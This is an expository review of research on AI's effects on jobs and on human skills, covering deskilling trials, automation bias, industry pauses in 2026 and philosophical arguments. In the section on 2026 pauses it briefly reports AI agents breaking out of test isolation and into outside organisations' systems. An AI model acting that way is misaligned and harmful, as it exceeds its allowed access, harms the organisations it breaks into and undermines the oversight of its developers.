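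The argument about accountability is stronger because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. If a bridge collapses or a patient dies, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor say that societies can require this through law and professional standards even if machines become very reliable. They expect future engineers to resemble crane operators, who control the machines that do the lifting.

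However, a rule that a person must be responsible can be met with very few people. According to Langlois, a worker in Adam Smith's time made nearly 5,000 pins a day, one person in Karl Marx's time could make almost 600,000 by looking after four machines, and one person in 1980 supervised 24 machines that made about six million. Somebody was in charge throughout, but by 1980 each pin needed about a thousandth as much labour. A hospital could likewise keep one physician to sign the work of a hundred machines.

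Whether jobs disappear then depends on how much more people buy. When machines made food cheaper to produce, people didn't eat much more, and most farm jobs disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite for software, since each fall in its cost has led people to use far more of it. According to *Automation Anxiety* (2013), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued in a 1966 review of Simon's book on automation that people's demand would eventually reach a ceiling. Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that farms and factories had shed workers for half a century but unemployment was below 4%, which he said showed that "economic institutions, not technology" determine the level of employment. He was right about that half-century, but no machine at the time could have done most of the new jobs in addition to the old ones.

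### Preferences and delays

Customers may also want a person to do the work. Computers have played better chess than any human champion for about twenty years, but people still watch the champions. Restrepo thinks such preferences would be weaker in medicine. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Probably few would, though many might still want a person to explain the diagnosis.

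Even useful machines can take decades to spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan uses the example of electricity in factories. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came after they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about forty years.

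A company that uses AI to write reports for managers who don't have time to read them has the same problem as those early factories. But Barnett and colleagues can accept this, because they expect delays. AI may also spread faster than electric motors did, since most users can access it through computers they already have.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's division of labour leaves out superintelligent AI, an idea they consider incoherent. That is an important omission. If a machine were much better than any person at judging its own work, human supervision might make the results worse, and the case for it would rest entirely on people's right to stay in control.

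### Choosing the direction of technology

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that societies choose what kind of technology to develop, so its course is not inevitable. They also argue that for most of history the people with power have made that choice.

Acemoglu and Johnson say that, contrary to common belief, higher productivity does not always raise wages, because employers pay more only if an *additional* worker has become more useful to them. They retell an old joke about a factory with two employees, a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man from touching the machines. Output per worker is enormous, but hiring a second man would add nothing. Even when extra workers are useful, they may need bargaining power to get a share of the gains. In Britain's industrial revolution, real wages barely rose for decades while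 working hours got longer. Wages rose later, when new industries created new kinds of work and workers gained unions and the vote.

Acemoglu and Johnson think companies now automate too much. One of their examples is the self-service checkout, which moves the cashier's work to the customer without making it much more productive. They blame excessive automation partly on American taxes, which fall more heavily on wages than on machinery and software, and partly on AI researchers' ambition to match people instead of helping them. They propose evening out the taxes, funding technology that makes workers more useful, and giving workers more say in how companies use it.

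This is persuasive where automating a job and assisting the worker would pay about equally well, because a modest tax could then change which one firms choose. But Barnett and colleagues are concerned with technologies whose advantages are quick and overwhelming. If a machine could do an accountant's whole job for a hundredth of her salary, changing the tax on software would not save the job, and a government would have to ban the machine or subsidise her salary to keep her employed.

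Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize in *Technocalvinism* (2025). He rejects total determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. The order can matter even if every technology arrives in the end. A country that decides how to share the income from machines before most wages fall is in a much better position than one that starts afterwards.

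### Employment so far

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because neural networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

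Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also plan examinations, talk to patients and advise other physicians. Hospitals have ordered more scans as scanning became faster and cheaper. Programs that reduce the number of readings, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial, let the same number of radiologists screen many more women. The example shows that a machine can be good at an occupation's best-known task without reducing the number of people in it, but not what would happen if a machine could do the other 64% of the job.

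The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University analysed payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for millions of Americans. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared workers of different ages. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The difference remained among workers at the same company, so it wasn't simply that companies with many exposed jobs were doing badly.

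The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks these trends on a dashboard, described in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). In the August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The gap doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs, because companies can also shrink a group by hiring fewer people, and some of those they didn't hire will have found other work.

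Other studies find little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Yale University's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT.

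The two sets of results are compatible, because an average over workers of all ages can hide a fall among the youngest, and the Danish records end before companies had agents that could do long tasks. Research by Federal Reserve economists, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, falls between the two. It found that employment of American software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than the economists would have expected without AI.

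Announcements of layoffs are much less reliable evidence. Since March 2025, New York has required companies that report mass layoffs to say whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of the about 25,000 workers laid off in the state. Companies may not answer candidly. But in one survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because of AI they were already using. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the Stanford results suggest, layoff reports won't show most of its effect. Young people who are never hired also don't get the practice that would have made them experts.

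### The pauses of 2026

The fourth premise is that nobody can stop everyone. Several AI companies stopped some of their own work in 2026, although competition had already weakened their promises to do so. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

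In July OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

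Barnett and colleagues would probably count these pauses as small barriers in the stream, because they lasted weeks and the companies then carried on. But the pauses refute the common, stronger claim that a company in a race can't stop at all, since OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals kept working.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something more ambitious in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Neither company could deliver the other two steps alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though his own company had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump said the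 United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The United States and China did agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks.

Nobody has yet tested whether the leading companies and countries could hold to a common limit. Enforcing such a limit would be easier in one respect than controlling encryption, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, whereas anyone could copy encryption software. It would get harder once a developer published a model's weights, because people can copy those as easily as software.

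All these measures were also about safety, not keeping people in work, and a safe model could still replace accountants. Governments could protect jobs without stopping the development of AI. They already decide who may prescribe drugs or sign a company's audit, and they can keep requiring a person without any other country's agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of rule more dependable than trying to slow the technology. It would work best for services that people buy close to home, such as nursing. A country that required human programmers would find it harder to stop its customers from buying cheaper software abroad.

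## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when machines do the thinking?

A law that requires a physician to sign every diagnosis protects patients only if she can tell when a diagnosis is wrong. If a machine has done her diagnosing for ten years, she may have lost that ability, and a younger colleague may never have developed it. Researchers have found some evidence of both problems, but many of their experiments lasted two hours or less.

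### Four ways to depend on a machine

A skill can *decay* when a person stops using it. To detect this, researchers have to test the same people, without the machine, before and after they come to rely on it.

A learner who has the machine from the start may never acquire the skill, which some medical educators call "never-skilling". The word *deskilling* covers both this and the loss of an existing skill, but the remedies differ. A refresher course may restore what an experienced physician has lost, while a trainee who never learned the skill needs to be taught it for the first time.

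*Cognitive offloading* means using something outside the head, such as a note or a calculator, to reduce the mental work a task requires. It is often sensible. A physician who looks up doses in a handbook loses little as long as she has the handbook. But people remember less of what they expect to find again. In a 2011 experiment by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, people who typed trivia into a computer later recalled fewer of the facts if they had expected the computer to save them.

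*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. It can happen without any loss of skill, because a physician who is able to spot an error may not look for it. It causes harm when the machine's output is wrong, whereas a lost skill matters most when the machine is unavailable. A study of one problem therefore provides little evidence about the other.

Offloading a skill to a machine may also lead to its decay. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way without it. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and the heaviest users had declined most. That would fit decay caused by offloading, but it is a correlation in 13 people.

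### The operator kept for emergencies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why skill decay is especially awkward for people who supervise machines. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over if something goes wrong.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions. A novice overcorrects, making the temperature, for example, swing above and below its target. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer control the process may have become a novice again. She also takes over only after something has failed, when the job requires more skill than usual.

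The operator's knowledge has the same problem. People retrieve what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

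Watching the computer is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge wrote that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as the computer makes them. A physician who signed the work of a hundred diagnostic machines would be in the same position.

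The operators of 1983 had learned to run their plants by hand. Bainbridge feared that automated plants relied on this experience, which later operators would not have. She suggested letting operators take control briefly in each shift, or giving them practice on simulators, though simulators cannot cover faults that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

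Bainbridge relied on other people's research and did not measure decay herself. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of her argument by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation removed. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Their thinking skills therefore seem to have declined more than their manual skills, although the study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation.

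### Experienced endoscopists

The most widely reported evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to search the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. A physician's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Physicians with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced a program in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The program was on for some days and off for others, so the same 19 physicians worked both with and without it. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

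In the three months before the program arrived, the physicians found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. That is 60 fewer patients per thousand (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). The rate fell at all four clinics, but the physicians found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before.

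The patients in the two periods were different people, and nobody had assigned them at random. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which hardly changed the result, but they could not so easily adjust for other events that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried physicians may have missed more. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

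Even with the program, the physicians found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the program's benefits, because physicians' unaided work had already got worse by the time researchers measured it. But the figure could also be lower because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because everyone was more rushed. In that case the program caused only part of the fall in unaided detection, or none of it.

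A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and not found it (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had a similar program, while they had it, and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

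| Physicians | Before | With the program | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the inexperienced physicians while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The trial was large enough that finding no clear difference in the experienced group is informative. The two studies can be compared by the *odds* of finding a growth, meaning the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one. In Poland, the odds after the program arrived were 0.69 times what they had been. For the experienced Norwegians the ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one falls outside that range, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.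 The trial is less informative about the inexperienced physicians, because three of them did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase and they were still learning the job throughout.

Both findings could be right. The Polish physicians were using the program on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect wears off after physicians stop using the program. Other researchers have found that physicians' eyes move less across the screen when such a program is running. If the Polish physicians had got into this habit, they might have searched less carefully on days without the program too. That would be bad for their patients, but it would be a lapse of attention, which they could correct much faster than a lost skill.

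### Students and programmers

The evidence about learners is stronger because researchers have run randomised trials. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute sessions, some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version, and some with only their books and notes. Then everyone took a test without help.

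KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with books, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those with books. So the tutoring version prevented the harm but didn't help students learn more, despite their extra success in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both chatbot groups had learned more than the students with books.

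Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutoring version gave hints and withheld answers, but teachers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The ordinary chatbot got only about half of the problems right, so some of the harm may have come from its wrong answers, which newer models would give much less often.

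In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults learning something for work. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without the assistant.

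The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) To judge the size of such a gap, researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, *s*, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / *s*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two groups' averages. Shen and Tamkin report *d* = 0.74. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer who worked without the assistant would outscore a randomly chosen one who had it about 70% of the time.

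The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need if they are to check a machine's work. The likely reason is that programmers who worked alone made more errors and had to fix them. The group with the assistant was only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The trial doesn't prove that AI makes people slower, though some readers took it as proof that AI makes them "slower and dumber", a reading the blogger Sean Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?*.

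Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those with the assistant by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
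| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who tried to understand the work did about as well as those without the assistant. But these groups were tiny. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or able, and might have done well anyway.

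### Giving up sooner

A larger set of experiments supports the finding and shows how much the details of a trial matter. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online. In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had each answer, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these problems, and the others solved 74%.

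Much of this gap may have arisen because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying from the assistant, so only six people were excluded from the assisted group, compared with 43 from the other. Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the experiment, excluding people based on a test taken beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant but only a fifth of a standard deviation. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% and 89%.

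Participants could also skip a problem. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. People who had lost the assistant skipped more often in all three experiments, though the difference in the second (10% versus 7%) could have been due to chance. They may have got used to solving problems in seconds, so that ordinary work felt slow, and they may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had less reason to persist than a student preparing for an exam.

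In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant. Those who mostly took answers from it later solved 65% of the problems alone, and those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had an assistant. People who had the assistant but chose to ignore it solved 89%, although they had received no more help than those who never had one. The most likely explanation is that people who ignored it were more determined to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints, so the hints themselves may not explain why they did better than people who took answers.

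None of these three trials shows whether the harm lasts, since the tests followed within minutes or hours. In a smaller trial, André Barcaui randomly assigned 120 Brazilian undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% of the questions right and the others 68.5%. About a third of the students missed the test, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

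### Essays and brain recordings

The study that attracted the most attention is probably weaker than any of these. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 54 people to write short essays in three sessions over several months, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used neither.

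Signals from different parts of the brain were least connected in the ChatGPT group and most connected in the group without tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essays, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. In a fourth session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and their brain signals were still less connected than those of people who had practised unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this lasting effect "cognitive debt".

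Milan Stankovic and colleagues questioned the paper's sample size, its analysis of the recordings and its reporting of results. Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, nine switching in each direction. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people they were compared with had already done it three times, so the difference may only reflect practice. Weaker connections aren't a sign of damage, since you would expect less activity in someone doing less work.

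The participants' failure to quote their essays is easier to believe, but less alarming. People remember little of a text they didn't compose. This offloading is harmless if the only purpose is to produce an essay, but it matters a great deal for a student, whose essay is meant to make her think about the subject. Kosmyna has asked journalists not to report that ChatGPT makes people stupid, a claim her experiment didn't test.

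### Accepting wrong answers

Experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a rating they attributed to an AI program, and deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%. These radiologists had not lost the ability to read a scan, because they read others well a few minutes earlier or later.

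Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania call a more general form of this *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In a 2026 working paper, they gave people questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to be wrong on some questions. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants' accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced cognitive surrender but did not eliminate it.

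Surrender can still be a good bet for someone who only wants the answer. If the assistant is right with probability *q*, and these effects stay the same, the average change in accuracy is

25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 15

percentage points. This is positive whenever *q* is above 37.5%, so even quite a poor assistant would help on average. But a person whose job is to catch the machine's errors is there for the cases in which it is wrong, and those are the ones in which surrender does harm.

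Others use the phrase "cognitive surrender" more loosely. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* is a 2026 study of students' mathematics that hasn't been peer reviewed. FutureEd quotes Rismanchian, who worked on the study, as worrying that cognitive surrender is spreading from word problems to writing and science. The concern here is that students skip the effort of learning, even when the answers they copy are right.

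### Go players and tutors

Professional Go players have had superhuman machines for a decade, and they have got better. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program much stronger than any person to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared that with her chance if she had played the program's choice instead. If her move left her with a 52% chance and the program's would have left her with 55%, she had lost three percentage points.

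The quality of Go play barely changed for decades, then rose soon after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had tried in the same position, and these were better than earlier new moves had been. Memory can't easily explain good moves in positions that no one had seen before, but it could explain some of the improvement, since players can learn a program's favourite openings by heart. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, who studied the same period, found the largest gains early in the game.

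The evidence that AlphaGo improved Go players' play is observational, so something else might have caused the improvement, though the timing makes that unlikely. It is harder to say how far the result applies to other work. Professionals can't use a program during a match, so they have to find every move themselves. Afterwards they can review the game with a program that shows how much each mistake hurt their position. Their income also depends on their unaided skill, unlike that of a programmer or an accountant whose employer provides the software.

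Some trials of AI tutors also found gains. Greg Kestin and colleagues tested one on 194 physics students at Harvard University in 2023. Each student learned one topic from the tutor at home and another in a class where students solved problems together. They learned more than twice as much from the tutor, typically in less time. The researchers had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor and instructed it to reveal only one step at a time. The students took tests right after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later.

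In a trial at Stanford University, Rose Wang and colleagues gave some of 900 human tutors a program that suggested what to say next. The program advised the tutors instead of the students, who still had to answer the questions themselves. Students whose tutors had the program were four percentage points more likely to master a topic than the other tutors' students. Among students of lower-rated tutors, the difference was nine points.

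An after-school programme in Nigeria produced even larger gains in six weeks. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of several extra hours with a teacher in the room.

### What separates harm from benefit

Learners do better when they have to attempt an answer before they see one. Go players do this in every match, and the successful tutors made students do it too. The best causal evidence is the comparison between the two chatbots in Turkey, although the tutoring version was also more accurate. By making an attempt, learners find out what they don't know and have a mistake to correct. But the attempt may not have to come first. The two programmers with the highest average score had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood.

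Explanations seem to help when people ask for them in order to learn, but they are much less reliable as a defence against automation bias. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A plausible explanation of a wrong diagnosis could make the physician's job harder.

The Polish physicians' detection rate fell even though they did nearly half of their later examinations without the program (648 of 1,382). Bainbridge argued that continued practice without the machine should prevent decay, but if the program did cause the fall, practice alone wasn't enough. The reason may be a lack of feedback. A physician who misses a growth sees an apparently healthy bowel and may never learn of the mistake, whereas a Go player soon discovers hers. Kahneman and Klein thought people needed quick, clear feedback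 to develop expert intuition, and people probably need it to keep that intuition too.

It is also difficult to make people practise without AI. In an early version of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers finally had to move to another platform and record people's screens, which schools can't do for homework.

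The table shows how long the researchers followed people, and which findings come from randomised trials and so are good evidence of cause and effect.

| Study | Who | Randomised? | Effect on unaided work | Followed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | High-school students | Yes | Worse with a chatbot, unchanged with a tutor | One session at a time |
| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers | Yes | Worse | About an hour |
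| Liu and colleagues | Adults online | Yes | Slightly to moderately worse | About 15 minutes |
| Barcaui | Undergraduates | Yes | Worse | 45 days |
| Kestin and colleagues | Physics students | Yes | Better | One lesson at a time |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced endoscopists | No | Worse | Three months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Endoscopists | No | No lasting change | Months after they stopped |
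| Shin and colleagues | Go professionals | No | Better | About five years |

The randomised trials have all studied learners, and nobody has followed them long enough to see whether they catch up. A programmer who scores badly on a quiz after an hour with an AI assistant may learn the same material the following week, when she has to fix her broken code. Or she may go back to the assistant each time and fall further behind. There is no randomised evidence that experienced people lose skills by using AI. Budzyń and colleagues want trials in which each physician works for some periods with the program and some without it, in random order. Such a trial would need long gaps between periods. If using the program also changes how carefully physicians search on the days without it, switching back and forth quickly would hide the effect.

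## What would become of human faculties if machines did most mental work?

Machines have never done most of a society's mental work, so nobody can test the effects in a trial, as researchers can when they compare physicians who use a program with physicians who don't. People argue instead from partial precedents, the oldest of which is writing.

### Plato on writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented letters and promised that they would make people wiser and improve their memories. Another god, Thamus, replied that learners would instead trust the written characters, stop using their own memories and have "the show of wisdom without the reality". Theuth calls his invention a *pharmakon*, a word that can mean medicine or poison, according to *Phaedrus Part IV Pharmakon and Logos* (2014).

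Thamus was partly right about memory. In the 1930s Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded Yugoslav singers who composed epic poems as they performed. One of them, Avdo Međedović, who could not read or write, dictated a song of more than 12,000 lines. Lord thought that singers who began learning fixed texts from books lost the ability to compose while performing. But writing let people follow proofs too long to hold in their heads and compare their observations of the sky with others made centuries earlier. Nearly everyone now thinks the gain outweighed the loss, though they may be biased because nearly all of them grew up reading.

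The analogy with writing fails at the most important point, because writing stores thoughts that somebody has already had, while these machines would form new ones. A physician who looks up dengue in a textbook still has to decide whether her patient has it, but a diagnostic machine would make that decision for her. The fact that people kept thinking after they stopped memorising is therefore weak evidence that they would keep thinking if machines did it for them.

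Socrates also complained that written words cannot answer questions. Language models can, so a reader can ask one what it meant. But Socrates wanted learners to be able to defend what they knew, and a student who gets a model to defend her essay may still be unable to defend it herself. She might learn how by questioning the model, if she wanted to.

### Russell and the chain of teaching

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, fears that many people would not want to. Stuart Russell, the co-author of the AI textbook quoted earlier, describes a future race of "lotus eaters" who grow feebler as machines take over the management of civilisation. He takes the picture from E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend on a machine for everything and can't repair it when it breaks down. His argument is roughly this:

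1. People have had to learn how their civilisation works because nothing else could run it.
2. If machines ran it, people would lose the incentive to learn this or teach it.
3. A generation that has not learned something cannot teach it to the next.
4. So people would stop understanding their own civilisation.

In the interview *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, transcribed by GoTranscript, Russell says that people have put much of their civilisation into books, "but the books can't run it for us". He estimates that keeping it going has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning, or about ten years for each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

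The third premise is weaker than it looks. A machine that could run a power station could probably also teach a curious teenager how it works, so people could regain knowledge they had stopped passing on. The exception is the situation in Forster's story, where people need the knowledge because the machine has failed, so it can no longer teach them. A few experts can also be enough to keep a skill alive. Very few people can design a jet engine, and everyone else who flies relies on them. Institutions sometimes preserve a skill as insurance, too. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite signals.

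People might lose the incentive to learn, and the trials with students and programmers suggest that many do learn less when they can get answers without effort. But those trials lasted only hours, so they can't show what would happen over generations. Physical work is a longer precedent. Machines took over most heavy labour in rich countries, and athletes are now faster and stronger than ever, but the World Health Organization estimates that nearly a third of the world's adults get too little exercise. Something similar could happen to thinking, with a few people reaching higher standards than before and many others hardly practising at all.

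Russell considers whether machines might stand back and make people exert themselves. He doubts people would put up with this, because "exertion is tiring" and they would be tempted to design slightly more helpful machines.

### Can a tool be part of a mind?

Russell counts what the machine does as something the person no longer does. Clark and Chalmers (1998) give a reason to question this in *The Extended Mind*, arguing that the mind does not have to stop at the skull. Players of the video game Tetris, for example, can turn a falling shape by pressing a button, which takes about a third of a second, or imagine it turned, which takes about a second. If turning the shape in the head counts as thinking, Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to deny that turning it on the screen does too.

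Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Nobody doubts that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto did too, and that his belief was in the notebook. They point out that he always carries the notebook, can consult it easily, trusts its contents, and accepted each entry when he wrote it. The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes this claim about beliefs from the claim that a device people always carry, such as a calculator, can be part of their thinking. She considers the claim about beliefs more contentious.

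On this view, a physician who always has a diagnostic program with her can still diagnose, but part of that ability is now outside her head. A language model is a poor match for Otto's notebook, though. Otto had accepted every entry in it, while the physician may never have considered the program's diagnosis, which is more like a colleague's opinion. Clark and Chalmers don't rule out that another person could be part of someone's mind, and mention a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes to eat.

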